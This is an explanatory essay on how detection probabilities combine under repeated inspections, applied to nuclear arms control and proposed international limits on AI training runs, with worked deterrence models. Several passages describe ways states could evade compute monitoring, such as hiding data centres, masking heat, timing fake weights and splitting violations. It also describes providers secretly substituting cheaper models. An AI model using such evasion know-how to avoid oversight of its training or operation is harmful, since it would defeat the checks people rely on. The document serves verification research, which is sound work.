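# Repeated Inspections and the Single Decisive Violation: How Detection Probabilities Add Up in Arms Control and AI Agreements

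## The problem: many checks, but perhaps only one act of cheating

Verification means finding out whether the parties to an agreement keep it. In arms control, a verifier (a rival state, or an international body such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes) carries out checks on an inspected state. A check is one inspection, measurement or sample that could reveal a violation. Few checks are certain to reveal one, because an inspector may visit the wrong building or arrive in the wrong week, and a sensor may be too coarse to pick up the activity. Each check therefore has a detection probability, the chance that it exposes a violation that is really there. Researchers have proposed the same kind of verification for agreements on artificial intelligence, such as a ban on training AI systems above a certain size.

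The value of a given detection probability depends on how often the other side has to cheat. Suppose each inspection has a 50 percent chance of exposing cheating. If the rounds are independent, a state that breaks its agreement in every round has a 1 in 1,024 chance of escaping detection for ten rounds. A state that breaks the agreement in one round, gets what it wanted, and then returns to compliance has a 50 percent chance of escaping detection. The verifier may continue inspecting for another twenty years at the same detection probability, but all of those later checks will be of a state that is complying.

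A state that wants a forbidden AI system may have to train it only once, much like the one-time cheater. But a long enough training run could span several checks, so it isn't obvious in advance how much of a verifier's effort would help detect such a violation.

### The covert adversary

The vocabulary for this problem comes from cryptography. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2007) deals with secure multiparty computation, in which parties who distrust each other compute a joint result, such as the winner of an auction, without revealing their private inputs. Cryptographers had mostly assumed either a "semi-honest" opponent, who follows the rules but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives, or a "malicious" one, who may do anything. Protocols that handle only semi-honest parties need little computation but give weak protection, while those that handle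 malicious parties were mostly too slow to use at the time.

Aumann and Lindell proposed an opponent in between, the covert adversary, which will cheat if it expects to get away with it but not otherwise. They thought this described "many business, financial, political and diplomatic settings", where companies and institutions may well be dishonest but can't risk the embarrassment of exposure. They assumed that such a party weighs the risk of exposure against the benefit of cheating, so the protocol's designers have to state how large that risk is.

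That number is the deterrence factor, written ε (epsilon). A protocol has deterrence factor ε if the honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε. Aumann and Lindell note that this guarantee "does not preclude successful cheating". A party that cheats undetected may learn the others' secrets or bias the result.

Their basic protocol shows where such a number comes from. One party has to send the other an encrypted program, which the receiver will run on both parties' inputs. The sender might doctor it. So the sender must supply two copies, and the receiver picks one at random, makes the sender open it for examination, and runs the other. If one copy is doctored, the receiver has an even chance of opening that one, which gives ε = 1/2. With ten copies ε rises to 9/10. (Ten copies don't bring the cheater's odds down to 1 in 1,024, because the receiver is not making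 ten separate attempts to catch the same act. The cheater doctors one copy and needs only that copy to escape examination, a 1 in 10 chance.)

Aumann and Lindell ran into the same difficulty that separates the two states above when they tried to write the definition down. Their draft required the honest parties to catch any cheating adversary with probability at least ε. Suppose an adversary cheats with probability 0.01 in each run and otherwise behaves honestly. Nobody can catch it in a run where it does nothing wrong, so the chance of catching it in any given run is at most 0.01. If ε is 1/2, no protocol can satisfy the draft definition. They concluded that the chance of detection has to scale with the chance of cheating. The final definition requires the honest parties to detect cheating with probability at least ε times the probability that successful cheating takes place. For this adversary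 with ε = 1/2, that comes to about 1 run in 200, while each act of cheating still carries a 50 percent risk of detection.

The detection probability is therefore the chance of catching an act of cheating. Runs in which nobody cheats add nothing to it, however many there are. If a verifier reports a thousand inspections over the life of a treaty, we still know very little about its chance of exposing one particular violation.

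Two other features of the definition matter outside cryptography. Aumann and Lindell require that a protocol practically never flag an honest party as a cheater, since otherwise a real cheater could blame a protocol error. They also give three versions of the definition, which differ partly in what a cheater can gain despite being detected. In the middle version it may still learn the other side's secrets, while in the strongest it gains nothing. For a treaty, the corresponding difference is between exposing a violation after the violator has benefited and exposing it in time to stop it.

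### From protocols to treaties

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is an AI model), brought the covert adversary into the discussion of AI agreements. A covert adversary may gain from breaking a rule but will try only if it can still appear compliant. In Shavit's proposal, which concerns rules on training large AI systems, the covert adversary is the inspected party, which he calls the Prover. The Prover may be a company under its own government's rules or a state under an international agreement.

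The borrowing makes sense because states in such agreements have the same mixed motives. A government that has signed a limit on AI training would presumably like the advantage of breaking it while keeping the agreement's benefits, including the other side's restraint. Shavit's precedent is the START series of nuclear arms treaties, under which Russia allowed random American inspections of its missiles in exchange for certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits. The last of those treaties, New START, expired in February 2026 (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

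Shavit's Prover cheats only if it can still appear compliant, which reads like a yes-or-no condition, whereas Aumann and Lindell's adversary may accept a sizeable risk of exposure if the prize is worth it. The difference may matter little for a company facing fines, but it may matter for a state that believes one AI system could decide a strategic rivalry, and it is more cautious to assume that such a state may gamble. The prize is also hard to take back. Shavit points out that once a forbidden run has produced a model, its owner can copy the model without detection and operate it on ordinary consumer hardware. Such a violation is decisive in the sense that a single success gives the violator most of what it wanted.

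### What a training run is, and what a check could look at

A modern AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which are set by training. Specialised chips run data through the model, work out how the weights should change to improve its output, change them slightly, and repeat this thousands or millions of times. Shavit (2023) described large training runs as using hundreds or thousands of these chips for weeks or months, and the largest runs have grown since then. A run's size is usually measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation by a computer. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) put the most powerful systems of 2024 at about 10^25 FLOPs and suggest an agreement could define an unauthorised run as one that exceeds a set number of FLOPs or lacks a licence.

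Activity on this scale is hard to hide completely. Wasil and colleagues list ten ways to look for it, and several need no cooperation from the suspected state: satellites can detect the heat of a large computing site, customs records can show an unexplained surge in chip imports, and a site's electricity use gives a rough estimate of how much computation it performs. They warn that energy estimates may catch only large violations, and they describe a way to evade each of these methods, such as building a data centre underground or pumping its heat into a lake.

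Signs like these can show that a big computer is busy. They can't show what it is busy with. Shavit observes that a permitted training run and a forbidden one need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data, so he proposes a check that works on the chips themselves:

1. At random moments, low-level software on each chip copies the portion of the model's weights that the chip is holding and records a fingerprint of it, a short code that in practice only that exact copy could produce. The moments have to be random because the owner could otherwise load fake weights just before each scheduled copy.
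2. The owner keeps a transcript of every training run: the data, the settings and the intermediate weights.
3. An inspector draws a random sample of chips and examines each one, either on site or after shipment to a neutral location. The inspector confirms from the serial number that this is the chip requested and that the owner hasn't quietly sold it, reads the stored fingerprints, and looks for physical signs of tampering.
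4. The owner must match each fingerprint to a transcript, and the verifier tests whether the transcript is genuine and whether the run it describes broke the rules.

One chip that carries a fingerprint from a forbidden run is enough to reveal the violation, so the inspector can check a sample instead of every chip. Shavit gives a formula for the sample size. Refusing to cooperate counts as evidence of guilt, much as it would in a financial audit.

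This is still only a design. Shavit acknowledges this and adds that hundreds of thousands of chips already sold may lack the necessary security features. Wasil and colleagues say that the real-world effectiveness of some hardware-based methods is still unknown. Still, a limit on the size of training runs gives inspectors something physical to examine, which other AI rules may not. Fujimoto and Benz describe a nuclear case in which two Soviet missiles looked identical from outside but only one was banned, and inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. They argue that no comparable measurement can yet show in advance that an AI system will cause harm.

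### What states have agreed so far

As of early December 2026, no agreement between states appears to provide for checks of this kind. The closest are understandings between the United States and China. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a meeting due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for advanced AI. They also agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Before the November summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). After the summit, he said Presidents Trump and Xi had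 agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

None of these comes with inspections. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) reports that the dialogue and the incident channel have no enforcement or verification mechanisms. It treats them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other, and not as arms control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the Shenzhen understanding. Monitoring it would be difficult anyway, because an outside inspector can measure the chips and electricity that a large training run needs but has very little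 to measure when checking whether an officer or a program made a decision.

The near-term prospects look poor. At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI while Xi urged safety coordination, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Lee and Hedlin (2026) argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that the two countries will take a long time to reach binding and verifiable agreements. They add that AI companies in both countries don't currently supply the information that even an incident channel would need.

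American AI companies that signed a White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies choose and pay the auditor, and the accord gives foreign governments no way to check anything.

### A running example

Suppose two states sign an agreement that bans training runs above a certain size, and one of them starts such a run anyway. The run takes 70 days. The verifier checks once a week, for a total of ten checks during the run, and each check has a 50 percent chance of exposing it.

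These numbers are illustrative. Nobody knows how often a real check on AI training would succeed, because no agreement has used one yet. The 50 percent figure matches the deterrence factor of Aumann and Lindell's basic protocol, and 70 days fits Shavit's description of training runs that last weeks or months.

In the example, ε = 0.5 is the detection probability of one check, and k = 10 is the number of checks that can reveal this particular violation. A weekly schedule produces about 260 checks over five years, but 250 of them have no forbidden run to find and so do not count toward k.

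If the ten checks are independent, the run escapes all of them with probability 1 in 1,024, the same as for the state that cheated in ten separate rounds. A single violation is then no safer for the violator than ten. But this result rests on assumptions that favor the verifier. Every weekly check can detect the run, and a failure one week does not make a failure the next week more likely. Detection on day 69 is worth as much as detection on day 7. The state cannot influence when or where the checks happen, and no check ever raises a false alarm. If only one of the ten checks could detect the run, with the other assumptions unchanged, the chance of escape would rise from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 2.

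## How detection adds up when cheating is repeated

If a check catches cheating with probability ε, the cheater escapes it with probability 1 − ε. Suppose the cheater faces k such checks and they are independent, so that the result of one does not change the odds of the next. It then escapes all of them with probability (1 − ε)^k, and the verifier catches it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − ε)^k

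| Checks (k) | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 19% | 75% |
| 5 | 41% | 97% |
| 10 | 65% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 88% | 99.9999% |

Repeating a weak check makes it much more likely to catch a serial cheater. Twenty checks, each with a 10 percent chance of detection, catch a serial cheater about as often as three checks with a 50 percent chance each.

The same reasoning gives the average number of times a serial cheater succeeds before being caught. The cheater succeeds at least once with probability 1 − ε, at least twice with probability (1 − ε)^2, and so on. These probabilities add up to (1 − ε)/ε, which is one success at ε = 0.5 and nine at ε = 0.1. Individual results vary widely around this average. At ε = 0.1, the verifier catches just over half of serial cheaters by their seventh attempt, but 12 percent complete twenty without being caught.

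Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Quantifying Late Detection in MC&A for Item Inventories*, a training module on accounting for nuclear material, uses Russian roulette to show how detection adds up. A player who spins the cylinder before every game has a 5 in 6 chance of surviving each one. The chance of surviving four games is 48 percent, ten games 16 percent and fifty games 0.011 percent. Spinning the cylinder makes the games independent. Without it, the single bullet must come up by the sixth pull, and the chance of surviving five pulls falls from 40 percent to 17 percent.

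The module applies the same arithmetic to an insider who has stolen an item from a store. If each inventory has a 10 percent chance of missing the theft, the thief's chance of escape is 0.10 after one inventory, 0.01 after two and 0.001 after three. Unlike the roulette player, the thief has acted only once, but later inventories can still detect the theft because the item is still missing. These figures depend on the inspectors drawing a new random sample each time. According to the module, they must examine 90 items out of 100 to have a 90 percent chance of noticing that a single one is gone. If they examine the same 90 at every inventory, they will miss the theft of one of the other ten every time.

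For a serial cheater, the formula needs four assumptions:

- The state cheats in every round. This one matters less than it seems. Take Aumann and Lindell's party that cheats in one run out of a hundred, with ε = 0.5. It needs 200 runs to reach a 63 percent chance of capture, but it still averages one success before that happens. Cheating less often buys time and no extra successes.
- The checks are independent. If one failure makes the next more likely, k checks are worth fewer than k.
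- ε stays constant. In practice a state that has passed five checks may have learned how the inspectors work, and the inspectors may have learned something too.
- Capture ends the cheating.

### Whether later rounds deter the first act

The verifier will almost certainly catch a state that never stops cheating, but this prospect won't necessarily deter the state from ever cheating.

Suppose the state gains g from each undetected act and loses L when the verifier catches it, both measured against compliance. Let δ be its discount factor, the value today of one unit that arrives next round, and let V be the value of cheating in every round until capture. In the current round the state gains g with probability 1 − ε and loses L with probability ε. With probability 1 − ε it also reaches the next round, where it faces the same prospect again, worth δV today. So

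V = (1 − ε)g − εL + δ(1 − ε)V

and therefore

V = ((1 − ε)g − εL) / (1 − δ(1 − ε))

The numerator is the average result of a single act and the denominator is always positive, so V is positive exactly when that average is positive. The same holds if the number of rounds is limited to T, because V is then the numerator multiplied by the first T terms of 1 + x + x² + …, where x = δ(1 − ε), and that sum is positive for any T.

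For example, let ε = 0.1, g = 10 and L = 50. One act is worth 9 − 5 = 4 on average. Without discounting (δ = 1), serial cheating is worth 40, because the state averages nine successes, worth 90, and loses 50 once, when it is caught. With δ = 0.9, serial cheating is worth about 21. If L is 100, one act is worth −1 and serial cheating without discounting is worth −10, so repetition magnifies an expected loss as well as an expected gain.

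This all-or-nothing pattern also appears in *Optimal Pilfering Policies for Dynamic Continuous Thieves*, a mathematical study of habitual shoplifters and people who siphon petrol. Over an infinite horizon, a thief who maximises profit either never steals or steals at the maximum rate. A risk-averse thief steals at a rate in between, but the formula for V assumes that the state is indifferent to risk.

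The study gives a different result for a thief with a finite life, who stays honest when young and steals at the maximum rate towards the end. This is because the punishment continues after arrest, and an old thief will not bear it for long. A treaty with an expiry date could produce the same behaviour. Suppose it lasts ten rounds, ε is 0.5, each undetected act gains the state 4, and capture reduces the state's payoff by 1 for every round the treaty still has to run, counting the current one. The best plan is then to comply for eight rounds and cheat in the last two.

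Unequal opportunities have a similar effect. At ε = 0.5, a violation that gains 3 if undetected and loses 2 if caught is worth 0.5 on average, so a state considering only this violation will attempt it. Now suppose the state will also have one chance, in the next round, at a violation that gains 20 with the same possible loss. Complying now and cheating in the next round is worth 9 on average. Cheating in both rounds is worth only 5, because half the time the state is caught in the first round and loses the second chance. So the state complies now, and the verifier cannot infer from its clean record what it will do when the larger opportunity comes.

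Verification can also fail if getting caught does not end the cheating. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) studies companies that are paid to run a particular AI model but may secretly run a cheaper one. To discourage this, each company must post a deposit. The system re-runs a random share of the queries and confiscates a fixed fraction of the remaining deposit whenever it finds a substitution. The company then continues with a smaller deposit.

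Suppose the deposit is 100, the chance of detection is 50 percent, the fine is 20 percent of the deposit, and cheating saves the company 10 per round. The average fine for the first act is 10, so the company breaks even. After one fine the deposit is 80 and the average fine is 8. After two fines they are 64 and 6.4, so each fine makes the next act more attractive. Under the formula Shang and colleagues derive, with a discount factor of δ = 0.9, the deposit would have to be 190 to make permanent cheating unprofitable. At 150, the first act loses money on average, but a company that keeps cheating still comes out ahead.

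Under the settings Shang and colleagues consider realistic, the shortfall is much smaller. In one case, the average fine has to be about 4 percent higher than in the single-act calculation. Three existing services passed the single-act test but failed the repeated one, with extra profits from cheating of roughly 1.5 to 8 percent. These profits are estimates from a calibrated model, and nobody observed the cheating. If a cheater loses the whole deposit and the relationship ends at the first detection, the single-act test is enough, which agrees with the formula for V.

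Sanctions on a state may well work like the shrinking deposit, since a government that has already lost most of its foreign trade has little left to lose from a second violation. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a proposal for catching false reports in supply chains, claims that repeated play only strengthens deterrence. That claim therefore seems too general, though it holds where a party that is caught loses future business it values, because that business is part of L.

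### When capture takes back earlier gains

We have assumed so far that the state keeps whatever it gained before it was caught. If the verifier can take those gains back, for instance by seizing a hidden stockpile, each new violation puts everything the state has gained at risk.

*Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a textbook chapter on when to stop a series of gambles, works out when a burglar should retire if he loses everything when the police catch him. Suppose he has accumulated x, an average burglary brings g, and his chance of being caught each time is ε. If he stops, he has x. If he tries once more and then stops, he has (1 − ε)(x + g) on average. Another burglary is worth the risk only while x is below (1 − ε)g/ε, and the chapter proves that stopping at this threshold is the best possible rule. With equal hauls and ε = 0.5, he should retire after one success. At ε = 0.1 he should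 retire after nine, though he has only a 39 percent chance of getting that far. According to the blog post *burglar problem* (2016), the threshold is the same if he has only a fixed number of days left.

Adding a penalty L to the forfeited gains lowers the stopping point by L. With the earlier numbers (ε = 0.1, g = 10, L = 50), the state should stop when it has accumulated 40, which takes four acts. The plan is worth about 9 on average, compared with 40 when the state could keep its gains.

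Forfeiture greatly reduces the value of cheating here, but it doesn't deter the first act, when the state has nothing to forfeit. It does limit the number of acts that follow. The verifier may then face a state that cheated four times, escaped detection, and stopped, so further inspections of current activity will find nothing. Forfeiture also requires something that others can seize or destroy, which is hard to arrange for an AI model because its owner can copy it.

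### Projects that need many undetected successes

Some violations bring no benefit until the state has succeeded several times. For example, a state might need to divert a little nuclear material from each of N shipments to have enough for a weapon. If it is caught with probability ε each time, and getting caught once ends the project, it succeeds with probability (1 − ε)^N.

Compounding does deter cheating here. Let G be the gain from the finished project and L the loss from being caught at any stage. Starting the project is worthwhile on average only if G/L is greater than 1/(1 − ε)^N − 1. For ten steps at ε = 0.5, the gain must be more than 1,023 times the loss. At ε = 0.1, it must be more than about 1.9 times the loss for ten steps and 7.2 times for twenty, so a weak check deters little unless the project is long.

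Deterrence also weakens as the project advances. A state that has completed seven of ten steps has three left, and at ε = 0.5 it will continue if the gain is more than 7 times the loss. A state that would not have started from nothing may therefore finish if it took the first seven steps before the agreement existed. Knowing how far each party had got when it signed would help a verifier.

A thief who needs more items is also easier to catch in a single inspection. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's sampling tables, inspectors who want a 90 percent chance of detecting a theft from a stock of 100 items must examine 90 items if one is missing, 68 if two are missing and 43 if four are missing.

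A state might divide a large violation into smaller ones that are harder to see. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) estimates the strength of a verification regime by its weakest part, on the grounds that a rational violator will choose the route where detection is least likely. For simplicity, it leaves out violations built up from several smaller ones, but notes that the chance of detecting these may be higher or lower, depending on the individual probabilities and how they are correlated.

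Suppose a single large violation carries a 50 percent risk of detection, and the state could instead divide it into ten pieces that must all go unnoticed, with each piece's risk independent of the others. If each piece carries a 10 percent risk, the total risk rises to 65 percent, so the state does worse by dividing the violation. If each carries a 5 percent risk, the total falls to 40 percent. The total stays at 50 percent when each piece carries a risk of about 6.7 percent.

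The 70-day training run with a weekly check resembles a ten-step project, because the state has no finished model until the run has gone undetected through all ten checks. The growing chance of detection should deter the run just as strongly, provided that each check can reveal it.

The resemblance ends after the training run. A finished model stays useful for years, so the state benefits for many rounds after taking the risk once, while a serial cheater has to take a new risk for each round's gain.

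In *When One Leak Pays Forever*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) calculated how this affects the penalty. They study a committee that jointly holds the key to encrypted blockchain transactions. If enough members act together, they can sell the key to a trader, who profits from reading other people's orders before they go through. The sale is public and the sellers lose their seats permanently, so it happens only once.

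If the key stays valid for T rounds and each round's orders are worth 1, the penalty has to be at least T to deter someone from selling the key. If the committee changes the key every round, a leaked key reveals only one round, so a penalty of 1 is enough. If the key never expires and the discount factor is 0.9, the penalty has to be at least 10. When punishment is uncertain, Lin and colleagues treat the penalty as the fine multiplied by the probability of tracing the leak, so a 50 percent chance of tracing doubles the fine required.

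Once a state has a copy of a trained model, nobody can revoke its access, although better models will presumably reduce the copy's value over time. The penalty for a forbidden training run would have to at least equal the model's total value to its owner over that time.

### What covert security promises over several runs

Cryptographers face a version of this question when parties run several protocols one after another. They answer it by proving composition theorems, which show what guarantees still hold when protocols are combined.

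For the weakest of their three definitions of covert security, Aumann and Lindell proved that a sequence of secure protocols is itself secure, with a deterrence factor ε equal to the smallest one in the sequence. The guaranteed factor for ten runs with ε = 1/2 is therefore still 1/2, rather than 1,023/1,024, the chance of catching a party that cheats in all ten if each run independently has a 1/2 chance of detection. Adding one run with ε = 1/10 lowers the guarantee for the whole sequence to 1/10.

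A guaranteed detection probability has to hold against every possible adversary, including one that cheats only in the run where detection is weakest. The other runs don't add to that adversary's chance of being caught. An adversary that cheats in all ten runs faces the compounded risk if the checks are independent, but a guarantee that covers both adversaries can't be higher than the risk to the one that cheats once.

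The proof replaces the real runs, one at a time, with an ideal version in which a trusted outsider does the computation. Each replacement changes the outcome by at most the chance that the honest parties catch cheating in that run, divided by that run's ε. Adding up these changes shows that the chance of catching cheating somewhere in the sequence is at least the smallest ε times the chance that cheating succeeds.

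For the two stronger definitions, Aumann and Lindell proved a more flexible result. A designer can build a large protocol out of smaller covert-secure ones, analyse it as if a trusted party carried out each small one and caught cheating with that protocol's probability ε, and then substitute the real protocols without losing the guarantee. The parts can have different factors, and the designer must account for them when proving a factor for the whole. Aumann and Lindell announced this kind of theorem for all three definitions in their 2007 conference paper, but in the 2010 journal version they withdrew the claim for the weakest one, for which they had neither a proof nor a counterexample.

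To raise the deterrence factor itself, the parties have to do more checking within a single run. In the journal version, the main protocol has

ε = (1 − 1/ℓ)(1 − 2^(1 − m))

where ℓ is the number of copies of the encrypted program that the sender supplies and m is the number of pieces into which the protocol splits each bit of the receiver's input. Three copies and three pieces give ε = 1/2. The amount of data the parties exchange grows in proportion to the number of copies. Matching the 1,023 in 1,024 that ten independent rounds achieve against a serial cheater would take more than 1,024 copies in one run.

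## What detection probability deters a single violation

Later rounds do nothing to deter a state that means to cheat only once, so the verifier needs a detection probability that makes that one act unattractive by itself. As before, the state gains G if it escapes detection and loses L if the verifier catches it. Let q be the effective detection probability, the chance that the verifier catches this violation in time to matter. Cheating is then worth, on average,

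(1 − q)G − qL

It does not pay if this is zero or less, which means

q ≥ G/(G + L)

or, in terms of the stakes,

G/L ≤ q/(1 − q)

The right-hand side is the odds of being caught. At q = 0.5 the odds are even, and the check deters a state that would gain no more from an undetected violation than it would lose if caught. At q = 0.9 the odds are 9 to 1, and the check deters a state that would gain up to nine times what it would lose.

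*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus 2004) derives this condition for arms control treaties. Officials and political scientists had often complained that such models assume a state might break a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus replies that showing compliance is a state's best choice requires working out what the state would get from violating the treaty.

He also applies the idea to ticket inspections on Munich's public transport. If a ticket costs 3 and the fine is 60, inspectors have to check 5 percent of passengers, which is the fare divided by the fine. This matches G/(G + L) because a fare dodger who is caught still gets the ride. Paying 60 instead of 3 leaves him 57 worse off than an honest passenger, so L is 57 and G/(G + L) is 3/60. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) gives the same rule for any offender who keeps the proceeds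 and pays a penalty.

| Gain relative to loss (G/L) | Detection probability needed | Independent 50% checks | Independent 10% checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 7 |
| 10 | 90.9% | 4 | 23 |
| 100 | 99.01% | 7 | 44 |
| 1,000 | 99.90% | 10 | 66 |

With n independent checks that each have a 50 percent chance of detecting a violation, the verifier deters any gain up to 2^n − 1 times the loss. Each extra check roughly doubles that limit, so going from one check to ten raises it from 1 to 1,023. The ten weekly checks of the 70-day training run have the same limit as the ten-step project, which is just enough to cover the bottom row of the table. If only one of those checks could reveal the run, they would cover only the top row.

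These are the checks needed for one suspect. Avenhaus and Kilgour (2004), in *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, studied an inspector who divides fixed resources between two suspects. When each addition of effort raises the chance of detection by less than the last, as with repeated independent checks, the inspector should spread the effort over both suspects. Two states that each need four checks therefore require eight in total.

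A detection probability can meet the condition even if a violation would probably succeed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that agree to pause the development of advanced AI. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, and a secret advance that succeeds is worth 3.2. If the rival discovers the advance in time, it resumes its own programme, and the resulting race is worth 1.0 to each. So G is 0.7, L is 1.5, and a detection probability of 32 percent is enough to meet the condition. A country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time.

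With Gan's illustrative numbers, the two countries would need six times as much monitoring to hold the chance of a successful breakout to 10 percent. Neither would agree to pay for that, because the agreement would then be worth less to it than the race. The most monitoring they would pay for gives a detection probability of about 49 percent.

### Why the gain can be so large

The gain from most rule-breaking is limited by the size of the act. A fare dodger, for example, can't save more than the fare. Other violations, such as diverting nuclear material from one shipment after another, bring most of their gain at a threshold. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), a mathematical study of violators who may act several times, assigns the highest reward to the point where the violator has enough material for a bomb.

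A state might see a forbidden training run in the same way if it believes the resulting system would settle a strategic rivalry. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes the benefits of a violation may look large enough for states to spend billions of dollars on defeating verification. G/L ratios of 100 or 1,000 are therefore conceivable, although nobody has measured one. The relevant gain is the value the state's leaders put on success, and they may be wrong about what the system will do.

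The verifier can also reduce the gain by making violations expensive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes raising the cost by several orders of magnitude, for example by making a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long. If concealment costs the state c whether or not it succeeds, the condition becomes

q ≥ (G − c)/(G + L)

With G = 10, L = 1 and c = 2, the required probability falls from 91 to 73 percent, so two checks that each have a 50 percent chance of detecting the violation are enough, instead of four. Leaders who consider the prize decisive may give little weight to a cost of a few billion dollars. They would probably give more weight to a delay of years, because the rival might win the prize first.

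### When success protects the violator

L is fixed in this condition, but a decisive violation may lower it, because the success that brings the gain also limits how other states can respond. A government whose forbidden AI system has given it a commanding military lead can ignore a penalty that would have hurt it a year earlier.

In the first row of the table, the gain and the penalty are both 10. Suppose that other states are certain to learn of a success eventually, because the winner will use its new system. If they could still impose the full penalty then, it would cancel the gain, and even a small chance of being caught earlier would deter the state. If the winner can avoid nine-tenths of the penalty, success is worth 10 − 1 = 9, and the verifier needs a 9/(9 + 10) = 47 percent chance of catching the run before it succeeds. With no penalty after success, the verifier would need a 50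 percent chance, so the threat to punish a winner lowers the required detection probability by only three percentage points.

The verifier should therefore not count discovery after the fact as part of q. In the second row, G is 10 and L is 1. Suppose the verifier has a 50 percent chance of catching the run in progress and is certain to learn about it later. If a state that completes the run before being caught suffers only a tenth of the penalty, cheating gains it 0.5 × 9.9 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.45 on average, so it will cheat. This is true even though counting later discovery would put q at 100 percent, above the 91 percent the table requires.

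A violator may also keep the gain after being caught. As Shavit pointed out, the owner of a trained model can copy it without detection, so a state that has finished its training run is in the same position as the fare dodger. To deter it, the penalty must exceed the gain even if detection is certain. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 11, the state ends up 1 worse off if caught than if it had complied, and the required detection probability is again 91 percent. If its new strength lets it avoid a tenth of the penalty, it loses 9.9 and keeps 10, and no detection probability can deter it.

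### Iklé: what follows detection

Fred Iklé made the underlying point at RAND, an American research organisation, when the United States was debating a ban on nuclear tests. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a potential violator unless he fears that the consequences will outweigh his gains. He examined four kinds of consequence:

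1. the reaction of world opinion
2. the political reaction of the injured country
3. military measures by which the injured country restores the situation that would have existed without the agreement
4. military and political measures that go beyond restoration

Iklé returned to the subject in a 1961 article, which Roberts (2001) revisits in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. He also doubted that the injured country would sustain a political response, since its government might put other policies ahead of answering a past violation. A violator could try to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction", so it had ways to reduce L as well as q.

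Iklé summed up the violator's view of the third kind, restoration, as "heads you lose, tails we're even". L is then zero, so the required detection probability is G/(G + 0), or 100 percent, and any chance of escape makes the attempt worthwhile. This assumes that the violator valued the agreement no more than having no agreement. The response in Gan's model is also pure restoration, since the injured country only resumes the race, but L is 1.5 because both countries prefer the agreement to the race.

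Iklé thought that measures beyond restoration would deter more, because the violator would risk a lasting military setback. But to impose them, the injured side has to accept a heavier defence burden and the risk of faster military competition. A violator that doubts the injured side will accept these has little reason to be deterred.

Gan works out when such a threat is credible. The injured country will resume the race only if racing is better for it than waiting while the other side advances. In his main example, racing is worth 1.0 and waiting 0.6, so the threat is credible. He then tries much higher risks, with an 80 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race from the start and 2.3 percent if they keep a three-year pause. At these risks, the country that is ahead would rather wait than race. It would not respond to a secret advance even if the advance were discovered, so no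 amount of monitoring would deter one. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research during the pause has made a race less dangerous.

Research on AI agreements has mostly concentrated on detection. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce such agreements, ends its analysis at the detection of a violation and does not specify what response would deter one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) does consider consequences, and argues that agreements can favour cautious states if the downsides of violation exceed what a state gives up by complying. Downsides of that size are enough to deter a violation only if the probability of detection is at least 50 percent. At 10 percent, they have to be nine times as large as what the state gives up.

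### Where the condition can mislead

The verifier does not know G or L. Gan says that no evidence guides the values he assigns to a country's survival and to strategic control, and a real verifier would also have to guess. If the verifier underestimates the gain tenfold, three or four extra independent checks, each with a 50 percent chance of detection, are enough to make up for it. Errors in q are more serious when the stakes are high. If q is actually 99 percent instead of 99.9 percent, the largest G/L that the verifier can deter falls from 999 to 99.

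States also differ in their attitude to risk. The formula assumes that a state cares only about average outcomes, but a cautious government may give a loss more weight than an equal gain. If it counts losses double, the 91 percent in the second row falls to 83 percent, and three checks are enough. Deterring a risk-seeking state that counts losses at half their value takes 95 percent, or five checks. Iklé expected political and economic sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, who are presumably more likely to cheat.

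A government may also gamble on a violation because it expects to do badly if it complies. Suppose a state in the second row believes that complying will leave it behind its rival, and values that outcome at −0.9. Relative to complying, its gain from success rises to 10.9 and its loss from being caught falls to 0.1. The ratio of gain to loss rises from 10 to 109, and the verifier needs seven checks instead of four, although the prize and the penalty have not changed.

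Deterrence depends on what leaders believe about q and L. Suppose G/L is 100 and the verifier would catch the violation 99.9 percent of the time, but the leaders think the figure is 95 percent. Odds of 19 to 1 are too low to deter them, so they will cheat, and the verifier will almost certainly catch them. A verifier can reduce this danger by showing what its methods can do, though doing so may help others evade them.

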